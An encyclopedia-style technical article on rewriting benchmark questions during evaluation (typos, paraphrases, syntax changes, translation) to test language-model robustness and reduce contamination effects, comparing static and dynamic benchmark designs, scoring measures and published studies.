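# Rewriting benchmark inputs at evaluation time to test the robustness of language models

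## What it means to rewrite test questions during an evaluation

A benchmark is a set of test questions with stored answers that researchers use to compare language models. In most benchmarks, every model gets the same questions in the same words. Rewriting benchmark inputs at evaluation time means that the evaluation software changes the wording, spelling, length or language of each question before the model receives it. Researchers then check whether the model still answers correctly.

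Evaluators rewrite test questions for two reasons. People type carelessly and phrase things in their own way, so a score on clean text may overstate how well a model will serve them. Questions published on the web also tend to end up in training data, so a model may have already trained on the exact question and its answer.

### The parts of an evaluation

The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces a benchmark to inputs, expected outputs and a scoring function that compares a model's output with the expected one. An input and its expected output form an item, and the expected outputs of all the items form the answer key. A prompt template adds fixed text around the question, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter. To determine the model's answer to a multiple-choice item, the scoring function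 may read the letter the model writes or take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

If $x_i$ is the input of item $i$, $y_i$ its answer in the key, $p$ the template, $M$ the model and $S$ a scorer that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, then accuracy over $N$ items is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(M(p(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The template belongs in the formula because the score depends on it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a broad evaluation project, therefore specifies each run as a scenario, a model with an adaptation process (how the model is made to do the task), and one or more metrics.

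### Transformations and variants

A transformation is a function $t$ that takes an item's input $x_i$ and a seed $s$ and returns a changed input, the variant $t(x_i, s)$. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as which letters a typo generator swaps, so the same input and seed always give the same variant. To compute the accuracy on variants, we replace $x_i$ with $t(x_i, s)$ in the formula and keep the template, the model and the scorer the same.

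*perturber*, an open-source tool from IBM (Tran, 2026), follows this definition strictly. Each call applies one transformation, and the output depends only on the text, the transformation's name, its parameters and the seed. In Tran's tests, all 63 deterministic transformations gave identical output over 20 repeats with five different seeds. Tran does not guarantee this for another 16 transformations, which use a language model to write paraphrases and similar rewrites. Users can chain transformations, but the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives a different string.

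A transformation in this sense does not depend on the model under test. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a robustness toolkit, distinguishes it from an adversarial attack, which uses the model's prediction scores to search for an edit that makes the model fail. An attack shows that some damaging edit exists, while applying a transformation to a whole benchmark estimates how often one kind of change matters, which is usually closer to what a user of the model wants to know.

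The most important property of a rewrite is whether it preserves meaning, which can be defined in different ways. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a task-based definition, under which a rewrite preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. A change of tone is therefore acceptable. Tran instead had a language model judge whether two texts mean the same thing. On a small corpus of six texts, the model often judged the meaning to be different when the rewrite put a persona or an emotional plea before the original. The task-based definition is the relevant one for an evaluation scored against an answer key, because such a preamble changes the message but not the correct answer.

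Changing a question's meaning makes it a different question, which needs a new answer. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) turn "everyone loves dogs" into "no one loves dogs", which may reverse the correct label in sentiment classification. For their classification tasks, they had annotators label the modified texts without seeing the original labels, and counted a model as robust if its prediction changed along with the label.

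Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a rewritten question is still the same question. The results in *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) suggest that a larger score drop does not mean a larger change in meaning. Contributors tagged transformations by hand according to whether they always preserve the meaning, may change it or always change it. On four text-classification models, 22 transformations tagged as highly meaning-preserving lowered the scores more on average than 20 tagged as possibly changing the meaning.

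### One question, four rewrites

A benchmark might include the short question "Which of these planets is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth". The answer key lists B.

| Rewrite | What the model receives | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Of the planets listed, which one orbits at the smallest distance from the Sun? (options as before) | The relation in question, here distance from the Sun |
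| With typos | Whcih of these planets is clsoest to the Sun? (options as before) | Every word recoverable by a reader, the option names intact |
| Padded | The Sun is a star, and eight planets travel around it. Which of these planets is closest to the Sun? (options as before) | The question itself; the added text must not supply or contradict the answer |
| Translated into German | Welcher dieser Planeten ist der Sonne am nächsten? (A) Venus (B) Merkur (C) Mars (D) Erde | The sense of every term and the order of the options |

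All four variants keep B as the answer, but each could easily have changed it. Rewording the question as "Which of these planets is the hottest?" changes the answer to Venus, whose thick atmosphere makes it hotter than Mercury. German has one word for Mercury the planet (Merkur) and another for mercury the metal (Quecksilber). A system that translates the options one at a time, without the question, may choose the word for the metal, which leaves the item with no correct option. Replacing "closest to" with "farthest from" is a legitimate meaning-altering transformation, but it changes the answer to Mars, and the scorer will mark every correct response wrong unless someone updates the key.

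The rewrites also differ in how much of the item they change. In his examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Tran changed only the question and kept the options and correct answer byte-for-byte identical, so any change in the model's answer had to come from the question's wording. A full translation can't isolate the effect of the question's wording in this way, because it changes the options too.

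### Two purposes

Evaluators rewrite test questions for two reasons. The first is to measure brittleness, the tendency of a model's correctness to change when only the surface of the input changes. The second is to reduce the advantage a model gets from contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies in its training data.

Measuring brittleness and countering memorisation call for different rewrites. Small edits suit the first, because if one misspelling changes the answer, the cause is obvious. They may do very little against memorised items. Chen and colleagues define exact contamination as the same item appearing in both the training data and the test. In syntactic contamination, the training data contain a version of the test item with different punctuation, spacing, synonyms or phrasing. Their example is a coding task that differs from its training copy only by an opening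 sentence, "You are a helpful code assistant for Python." By that definition, a lightly rewritten item from a contaminated benchmark is still contaminated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether to count such cases, because it is hard to tell whether a model has recalled an answer or worked it out.

A model may score lower on rewritten questions for several reasons. Suppose it answers 80% of the original items correctly and 70% of the variants. The model may be brittle, or it may have memorised the originals and lost that advantage when the wording changed. Some variants may also be harder than the originals or no longer match the answer key. These causes can occur together, and the lower score alone does not show which are present. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because a model may recall a memorised answer even when the question is reworded.

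Testing whether memorisation caused a drop in score requires a comparison with a model known not to have trained on the test items. If rewriting the questions lowers both models' scores by ten points, memorisation is not needed to explain the drop. Such models are hard to find among commercial systems because most developers keep their training data private, so the cleaner experiments deliberately train a model on the test items.

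### The order of work

An evaluation of this kind goes through seven steps.

1. State the claim to be tested. "This model tolerates ordinary typing errors" and "this model's score does not rest on memorised items" need different rewrites and different comparison models.

2. Choose the transformations, their strength and the behaviour expected under each. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sets out seven families of transformation, six of them meaning-preserving, each at five levels of severity. For noisy input and for padding the expected behaviour is simply "same answer".

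3. Generate the variants and check them before any model sees them. Gui and colleagues compute edit distance, the share of words replaced, similarity of meaning and a measure of fluency, and filter out poor samples. Otmakhova and colleagues used four human annotators per sample on their classification tasks. In the first round, which covered fluency and whether the intended change was there at all, most kinds of modification kept only 70 to 90% of their samples. Generated variants evidently need checking.

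4. Run the model on the originals and on the variants with the same template and settings. Otherwise the comparison also picks up the difference in set-up.

5. Score both sets with the same scorer, using a new key for any meaning-altering variants.

6. Compare the results item by item. A flip is a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two versions of one item, and flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

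7. Report the original score beside the score for each transformation, the flips in both directions, the number of variants discarded, and the seeds and parameters that another group would need to repeat the test.

Tran gives a good illustration of why the sixth step matters. One of his transformations swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". Its net effect on accuracy was close to zero for every model he tested, yet around fifty answers changed on each. Otmakhova and colleagues build their measure on such changes. With $o_i$ and $m_i$ standing for correctness (1 or 0) on the original and the modified version of item $i$, they compute

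$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

If 25 items out of 1,000 go from right to wrong and another 25 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but $U$, the percentage of items whose result changed, is 5. $U$ includes changes from wrong to right on the grounds that a model which gets an item right only after a change of wording was relying on the wording.

### Where the method comes from

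The practice is older than today's chatbots. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) corrupted the French, German and Czech source texts of translated TED talks. They swapped adjacent letters, scrambled whole words, replaced letters with neighbouring keys, and substituted real human errors collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. One German-to-English system fell from 34.79 on clean text to 9.25 with swapped letters and 14.02 with the human errors. Every word of four letters or more had a swap, so these figures describe dense noise rather than occasional typos. But they also varied the share of corrupted words for two systems, and found substantial losses from small amounts.

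*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general testing method called CheckList, which borrows from software engineering. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and any change in the prediction counts as a failure. In a directional test, the output should change in a known way. An invariance test needs no answer key because it compares a model's predictions with each other, but a model that gives the same wrong answer each time will pass. Swapping a single character with its neighbour in tweets about airlines produced failure rates of 5.6% for Microsoft's commercial sentiment-analysis service, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's.

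Toolkits followed in 2021. Gui and colleagues released 20 general transformations, 60 transformations for particular tasks, and 6,903 ready-made test sets derived from 24 existing datasets. Dhole and colleagues collected code from volunteers in return for co-authorship. The volunteers contributed 117 transformations, written to a common format with a seed as an argument, and 23 filters that select subsets of a dataset. The next year, HELM brought robustness into general model evaluation by including it among its general metrics, alongside accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its success rate). PromptBench, a Python library that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, concentrates on the instructions given to the model, according to Romanou and colleagues' comparison of earlier work.

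By 2026 researchers were attaching rewriting to the software that runs benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench as a wrapper around lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source evaluation program. The wrapper rewrites the questions, and the harness then runs each task under its usual configuration. Tran's tool supplies 68 named transformations that any harness can call, but it does not run the model being tested or compute scores. Tran objects that each study has been writing its own transformations, so results reported under the same name may not describe the same edit. In early work, for example, Belinkov and Bisk swapped letters in every longer word of a sentence, while Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one pair of characters in a whole tweet, and either edit could appear in a results table as "typos".

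## Choosing between fixed and freshly generated variants

Two research groups may define "typos" the same way and still run different tests, because they also have to decide whether every model receives the same misspelled questions, whether next year's models will receive them too, and whether outsiders may see them. Researchers call a test set static if its inputs are the same in every evaluation, and a benchmark dynamic if someone generates, changes or replaces the inputs over time or at each run.

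### Four designs

The simplest design gives every model the original items. An evaluator who wants rewritten items can generate variants once and freeze them, publish a generator with a seed and change the seed each round, or generate new variants each round and keep them private.

| | Untouched static set | Frozen variants | Variants from a published seed | Fresh private variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
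| Comparing models | Same questions for all | Same questions for all | Same questions if all models share a seed | Only within one round |
| Comparing years | Direct, until the items leak | Direct, until the variants leak | Requires rerunning old models when the seed changes | Requires rerunning old models every round |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can repeat the test | Anyone can repeat the test | Anyone can, if the generator is deterministic | Only the evaluator can, until release |
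| Cost | One run of the items | One generation and one round of checks | Cheap generation, repeated checks | Repeated generation, checks and reruns |
| Exposure to leakage | High | Rises after publication | Anyone can generate variants and train on them | Low until release |
| Quality control | Users find errors over the years | People can check every variant | People check the generator and a sample | Outsiders cannot check |

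The one big advantage of fixed variants is that people can check them all by hand before the first run and never have to do it again. Gui and colleagues' ready-made test sets work this way. But fixed variants leak like any other published questions, and developers can tune their models to them.

Evaluators can use a published seed to change the questions without changing the procedure. All models in a round should get the same seed, because otherwise one model may draw easier variants. If evaluators announce the seed only after the runs have finished, nobody can train on the exact variants in advance, and other groups can still repeat the test. If a language model writes the variants, the seed may not be enough to reproduce them, so evaluators have to save the variants.

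Private variants are the hardest to train on, although a company that runs its model on its own servers still receives every question during the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that outsiders cannot audit private questions and that publishing them for scrutiny can shorten their useful life. It suggests combining stable anchor items with refreshed hidden ones, dated releases and periodic human checks. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes CLEVA, a benchmark similar to the private design. CLEVA samples items without repetition for each round, then applies several rewriting strategies to each item.

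Changing the questions makes scores from different years hard to compare. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes dynamic benchmarks as keeping a comparable objective while individual items change. But two sets of questions can test the same skill and still differ in difficulty. To estimate the difference, an evaluator can run an old model on the new set. If the model scored 72% on last year's variants and scores 68% on this year's, the new variants are about four points harder for that model, give or take sampling error.

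The check assumes that the old model has not changed, which is risky with a hosted model. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for daily evaluation, cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers dropped from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Anchor items help detect such changes, because a model that gives different answers to identical questions has either changed or answered at random.

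*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that repair software, recommends static benchmarks for comparing methods under a stable protocol, and dynamic ones for testing the latest models when contamination is the main worry. Much the same advice applies to rewritten inputs. Fixed variants suit a study of brittleness, which needs clean, repeatable comparisons, while an evaluator worried about leaked questions has more reason to generate fresh ones.

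### Dynabench, LiveBench and DyVal

Rewriting starts from an existing item. Other dynamic methods produce new items, written by people, drawn from recent events or generated by a program.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where annotators try to write examples that a target model gets wrong but another person gets right. Other people verify the examples that fool the model, and later rounds use stronger target models. The validated model error rate is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of examples written. On the four initial tasks, it ranged from 33.24% for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) to 43.90% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks because their interfaces and target models differ.

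Human annotators can find weaknesses that a fixed list of edits would miss, but their time is expensive. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and validating one example cost about $1.00 for ANLI, the adversarial dataset from which Dynabench's inference task grew, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two conventional datasets. They expect costs to rise as models become harder to fool. The examples also depend on the model the annotators were trying to beat, so they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a fair test of future models. They suggest testing on all earlier rounds and on good static sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight.

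Developers can also train on the examples from each round. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* proves that when data collection and training alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. The result is worse when labels are noisy, for instance because annotators disagree.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and includes only those with an objectively correct answer. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the set of 1,000 turns over in roughly six months. The newest questions stay private for a month. The maintainers replace the oldest tasks and those easiest for current models, so an unchanged model's score will tend to fall. They therefore plan to run up to 50 models on 200 questions each month. By 2026 LiveBench had grown from six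 categories to seven, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims.

DyVal generates reasoning problems from scratch. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a program builds a random directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops, and turns it into text by fixed rules. For example, it might write, "a is 3, b is 4, c is the sum of a and b, and d is twice c. What is d?" More nodes and edges make the problem harder, and the program can compute the answer, 14, as it writes the question. This method suits calculation and logic, but it can't produce new questions about subjects like medieval history.

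A new question on Dynabench or DyVal has no original version, so evaluators cannot tell from a wrong answer that the wording caused it. Rewriting pairs each variant with its original, so evaluators can count how many answers flip. LiveBench also does some rewriting by changing the prose and answer order of competition problems. However, a rewritten variant still tests the same fact as the original, which is a problem if the fact and its answer have leaked together.

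### The argument against static test sets

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) argue in *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* that fixed test sets increasingly reward memorisation. They cite sharp drops in scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8k (school mathematics problems) when evaluators reorder the answers, rephrase the question or add distracting text. These changes should not affect a model that has the robust understanding the benchmarks are meant to test. They blame the use of fixed sets, which cannot stay unseen when developers train models on much of the web, and recommend synthetic benchmarks generated at evaluation time, so that no model can have trained on the exact items. They concede that dynamic evaluation has weaknesses too, but consider them tractable, unlike the structural weaknesses of static evaluation.

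The evidence that models are brittle only partly supports the case for fresh questions, because brittleness can lower scores even without memorisation. Fresh questions would remove any advantage from memorisation, but they would not make a model less brittle.

The protection against contamination also has limits. Chen and colleagues warn that publicly available output from a rule-based generator can end up in training data, so that a model trains on exactly the type of question it will be tested on. Rossiello and Subramaniam's guarantee applies to questions built from scratch, not to rewritten ones.

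Evaluators with enough money can solve much of the comparability problem by rerunning old models, but bad questions are harder to deal with. LatestEval uses a language model to write reading questions about recent texts, and Chen and colleagues cite human checks that found about 10% of its samples unfaithful to the text or unanswerable. In *BenchBench*, Zheng (2026) had several language models design test questions and found that tests with more invalid questions tended to be worse at telling models apart (a correlation of about −0.62). Skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with skill at designing them (about 0.37), so the highest-scoring model is not necessarily the best one to write the test. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety and privacy tests, adds that a model that writes questions and then takes the test may favour itself.

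### Criteria for a good dynamic benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria and conclude that existing dynamic benchmarks do not fully satisfy them. The original dataset is $D$, and the $i$-th run of the transformation produces the dataset $D_i = T_i(D)$.

Correctness is the expected agreement between the stored answers and the true answers to the generated questions. Rewriting starts with an advantage because someone has already checked each item's answer. But a careless rewrite can make that answer wrong, and any error in the original answer key carries over to every variant of the item.

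Scalability is the amount of data produced per unit of cost:

$$\text{Scalability} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{|D_i|}{|D| \times \text{Cost}(T_i)}\right]$$

Rule-based rewriting does very well here, since a computer can add misspellings to a thousand questions in seconds. But the formula rewards volume because it counts ten rewordings of one question as ten items, even though they test the same fact. A set of 10,000 variants of 1,000 questions provides less statistical information than 10,000 separate questions.

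The collision rate measures how much two runs overlap:

$$\text{Collision rate} = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\left[\frac{|D_i \cap D_j|}{|D|}\right]$$

A related measure counts how many runs it takes to reproduce every item from an earlier run. If overlap means identical text, random typos score well, because two seeds rarely misspell a long question in the same way. But Chen and colleagues also count lightly edited copies as contamination, so a low collision rate does little to rule out contamination in rewritten items. A transformation with no random choices, such as capitalizing every letter, has a collision rate of 1 because each run gives the same output.

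A harder test will lower scores even without contamination, so Chen and colleagues ask for stable complexity. They calculate the variance $\text{Var}(\Psi(D_i))$ across runs, where $\Psi(D_i)$ is the complexity of the variants in run $i$. This variance may be zero even when all the variants are harder than the originals, for example if every run adds the same 500 irrelevant words to every question. Evaluators should therefore also compare $\Psi(D_i)$ with $\Psi(D)$, the complexity of the original questions. Both checks require a suitable $\Psi$, and Chen and colleagues say that existing complexity measures do not generalise well between fields.

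Diversity covers both how much the variants differ from the originals and how much they differ from each other. Evaluators can measure both with word overlap or BLEU. Variants with typos differ little from the originals, and free paraphrases differ more. A small difference isn't a defect in a brittleness test, which calls for small edits.

The last criterion is interpretability, which means that people can follow how a question was produced. This matters because nobody can check a very large set by hand. A spelling rule meets this criterion easily, but a paraphrase from a language model does not, so it needs some other check, such as human review of a sample.

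Chen and colleagues judge that DyVal meets all six criteria at least in part. They give LiveBench no credit for scalability, collision, stable complexity or diversity, and Dynabench none for interpretability.

### Typical variants and worst variants

An evaluator also has to decide which variants to draw. Let $c_i(v)$ be the probability that the model correctly answers variant $v$ of item $i$. Two different averages over the $N$ items are

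$$A_{\text{typical}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q_i}[c_i(v)] \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{v \in V_i} c_i(v)$$

Here $Q_i$ describes how often real users would produce each wording, and $V_i$ is the set of variants that the evaluator allows. $A_{\text{typical}}$ estimates the accuracy users can expect. $A_{\text{worst}}$ is a lower bound on the accuracy under any choice of variants from the allowed sets. Accuracy may be even lower on wordings outside those sets, and an incomplete search may miss the worst wording inside them.

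Estimating typical performance requires knowing something about how users write. If one variant in ten is in capitals but only one user in a thousand writes that way, a plain average gives capitals a hundred times too much weight. Kiela and colleagues consider the average much less interesting than the worst case, because people may use these systems for critical tasks. But someone choosing a model to summarise meeting notes may reasonably prefer the average.

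Searching for the worst variant can make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't, because the lowest score may be due to chance. Suppose a model answers every wording of a question correctly 80% of the time. If an evaluator collects 5 responses to each of 10 variants and picks the variant with the lowest score, that variant's measured accuracy will be about 51% on average.

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) introduces a search tool for benchmarks that generate questions from templates. The tool keeps a confidence interval for the model's error rate on each template. It directs the next model calls to templates with a high measured error rate or an interval that still includes high values. Once the lower end of an interval rises above a chosen threshold, the tool certifies the template as hard and can use the remaining calls on other templates.

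QuickScope was compared with uniform random sampling on three benchmarks, with 20,000 model calls per run, and the templates that each method ranked as hardest were then retested. On DyVal and a set of grid puzzles, the top ten templates from QuickScope had an average error rate above 99%, compared with below 98% for uniform sampling. That gap is small, and the more useful result is that some templates that looked hard under uniform sampling were only moderately difficult in the retest.

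The search results also depend heavily on how difficulty is measured. When Lundy and colleagues searched DyVal for the highest error rate, 76% of the top 100 templates had a depth of 7 to 10, meaning long chains of steps. When they gave extra weight to errors on simple problems, 89% had a depth of 2 or 3, and the two lists shared only six templates. For rewritten questions, the sensible target is the largest drop in accuracy from the original to the variant, because a search for the lowest accuracy would mostly return questions that were already difficult.

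### A cost example

*GardenBench* describes a conflict between the rising cost of running benchmarks and the need to run them often. Rewriting makes it worse, because the numbers multiply. A test with 1,000 items, 10 variants of each, 5 responses per variant and 6 models makes

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times 5 \times 6 = 300{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

One response from each of the six models to each original item would take 6,000 calls. The evaluator also needs results on the originals for comparison, which adds 30,000 calls at five responses each. If a language model writes the variants one at a time, that adds 10,000 calls, but only once, since all six models can share the variants. An LLM judge that scores every response to a variant would add 300,000 calls. LiveBench's monthly limit of 50 models and 200 questions comes to 10,000 calls at one response per question.

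| Change to the test | Calls on variants | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 response instead of 5 | 60,000 | The means to separate the effect of a wording from a model's random variation |
| 3 variants instead of 10 | 90,000 | Rare failures and a good estimate of the spread between wordings |
| 200 items instead of 1,000 | 60,000 | Precision in the average and most of the detail by subject |
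| 2 models instead of 6 | 100,000 | Evidence on whether the effect is general |
| 1 random variant per item, 1 response | 6,000 | Any comparison between transformations on the same item |

An evaluator estimating typical performance can cut repeated responses first. Fifty wordings with one response each give a better average than ten wordings with five responses each, because the same number of responses covers more wordings, though fifty wordings need more checking. An evaluator searching for the worst variant needs repeated responses to tell a bad wording from an unlucky response.

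A compromise is to collect one response per variant and retest only where the result differs from the original. If 15% of the 60,000 results differ, collecting four more responses for each adds 36,000 calls, for a total of 96,000. This identifies changes that were due to chance but misses variants that the model answered correctly by luck, so the evaluator should also retest a random sample of the unchanged results.

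Adaptive testing reduces the number of items. As *LivingArena* (2026) describes it, adaptive testing updates an estimate of the model's ability as the model answers, and picks the most informative items from a calibrated pool. The calibration comes from earlier responses to the same items. A freshly rewritten question has no earlier responses, so the evaluator would have to assume that it is as difficult as the original, which is one of the things the test is meant to check.

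## Rewording the question

Evaluators who reword a question have to decide how to produce the new wording and which part of the prompt to change. Both decisions affect how brittle a model appears.

### Question, options and instruction

In a multiple-choice prompt, an evaluator can reword the question, the answer options or the instruction that the template adds around them.

Rewording the instruction can change a benchmark score much more than rewording the questions. Each reworded question affects only one item. Some rewordings will make an item harder for the model and others will make it easier, so the effects partly cancel over a thousand items. But all the items share one instruction, so if its new wording leads the model to do the wrong task, performance can fall on every item at once.

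Rewording the options is risky because the correct option is often a fixed technical term. *RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark of paraphrased multiple-choice questions, instructed its paraphrasing models to change only the question, not the options.

### Replacing words and rearranging sentences

The simplest programs for synonym substitution look up words in a thesaurus and often pick the wrong sense, such as replacing the "bank" of a river with "financial institution". A language model can use the context to choose the right sense. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replace words with synonyms while preserving the meaning and any specialist terms. The model also had to list every word it replaced, which makes the edits easy to check. For questions about a passage, it had to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged.

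To change the syntax, a program first parses the sentence, which means labelling its subject, verb, objects and clauses. It then checks which grammatical changes are possible. Kostić and colleagues allow a change from active to passive if the sentence has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it", and the main verb is not "have". Under this rule, "Which scientist discovered penicillin?" becomes "Penicillin was discovered by which scientist?" The rule correctly excludes "Mars has two moons", because "Two moons are had by Mars" is unnatural. Other rules move a question word, turn "gave the patient a drug" into "gave a drug to the patient", or move a clause from the start of a sentence to the end. If several rules apply, the program picks one at random, and a language model writes the new sentence from a template for that rule.

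If a language model follows specific rules for rewording a question, the evaluator knows what kind of change caused an effect. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for five kinds of rewording, including changing prepositions, using synonyms, making the style more formal, and switching between active and passive voice. When asked to switch voice, both models often rearranged the sentence without switching, added unrequested synonyms, or dropped part of the content.

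Chataigner and colleagues automatically filtered out failed rewordings and kept the original sentence when no candidate passed. This keeps the dataset complete, but every unchanged item brings the measured effect closer to zero. If a rewording lowers accuracy by six points on the items it changes, and only half the items change, the average drop is three points. Evaluators should therefore report how many items they changed.

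### Back-translation and free paraphrase

Back-translation means translating a question into another language and then back again. The main settings are the intermediate language, the translation system and the amount of randomness in its output. Going through a closely related language tends to produce almost the same sentence, while a distant one brings more variety and more mistakes. Information can also be lost in translation. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a question that depends on the difference may refer to the wrong person when it is translated back. The evaluator also has little control over what changes.

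Most recent studies ask a language model for a paraphrase. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question, with instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid negations, keep questions as questions and complete sentence fragments naturally.

Two of these requests could cause problems. A paraphraser told to avoid negations may reverse questions that ask which option is *not* true. HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks they used, gives the model the start of a scene and asks it to choose the right continuation, so a paraphraser told to complete fragments may write its own ending.

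In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, changing the structure neutrally in some and the tone in others. A filter removed any paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. An LLM judge then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and finally a smaller model checked that each version logically implied the other.

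The word-overlap filter removes near-copies, which would make a model look more stable than it is. But the checks on meaning may also remove valid rewordings that differ greatly from the original, so Faghih and colleagues describe their paraphrases as a conservative sample of the different ways people phrase things.

Selection can also happen after paraphrasing. *RoParQ* includes only questions for which a judge model was reliably correct on some wordings and not on others. Such a set is useful for training models to be more consistent, but it can't show how common inconsistency is, because it excludes the stable questions.

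### Lower scores with stable rankings

In the largest of these tests, Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models about 265,000 paraphrases of some 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The options and their order stayed the same, and each model's answer was the option number to which it gave the highest probability.

The researchers made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing the original or one of the five paraphrases for each question. They then checked whether each model's original score fell above, inside or below the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, the original score was above that range for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

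The count shows that scores usually fell, but gives little indication of how far. With thousands of questions, the middle half of the scores should span only a fraction of a percentage point, so even a tiny drop would be counted. Lunardi and colleagues plot the drop for each model but don't list the figures. They report that the models averaged 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. The average on the original questions works out to about 0.59 if every benchmark is weighted equally and about 0.55 if every question is. The average drop was therefore between about one and five percentage points, depending on how the 0.54 was weighted.

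Individual answers changed much more often, with an average of 15% to 30% of questions receiving at least two different answers across the six wordings. But consistency can also be a sign of a bad model. Six of the 34 models scored about 24% overall, with nearly identical results on each benchmark, as would happen if a model always picked the same option number. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79).

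The rankings hardly changed. The usual measure is Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether the same one leads in both rankings. Without ties, if $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs swap,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On all six benchmarks, $\tau$ between the original ranking and the ranking by typical score on the paraphrased questions was above 0.9, so fewer than about one in twenty pairs of models swapped places.

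The study's weak point is that nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases are sound because models gave more distinct answers as more wordings were added, regardless of order. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and a paraphrase that accidentally changed the question would also increase it. The equal scores on the first and fifth paraphrases show only that the later ones were no worse than the earlier ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from faulty paraphrases, and the study gives no way to tell how much. Lunardi and colleagues say they plan manual checks.

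Faghih and colleagues offer better evidence on this point, because human annotators checked about 1,250 of their pairs and judged the great majority to be equivalent. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with open answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3. Yet when GPT-4.1 answered the factual benchmark SimpleQA, the majority grade across all wordings differed from the grade on the original for 13.9% of questions, even though the two accuracies were almost equal (38.3% and 38.4%). The models gave their most probable answer each time, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

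### Synonyms and syntax compared

Kostić and colleagues compared changes in vocabulary with changes in grammar. They tested 23 models on questions from MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, a model answers by copying words from a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA is a set of clinical cases with open questions, and an automatic evaluator scores the answers against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

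| | MMLU (15,858 questions) | SQuAD (1,000 questions) | AMEGA (135 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop with synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 out of 50 |
| Average drop with new syntax | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 out of 50 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ with synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ with new syntax | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The SQuAD drops are in F1, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores of nearly every model on every benchmark. Changing the syntax had smaller, less consistent effects, and five of the 23 models did slightly better on AMEGA. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

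The MMLU result is the most striking, but it has another plausible explanation. The synonym procedure rewrote the whole item, including the options. One published example asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Psychologists call Maslow's theory the hierarchy of needs, so a model that misses the reworded answer may do so because it knows the standard term. The version with new syntax kept the original options.

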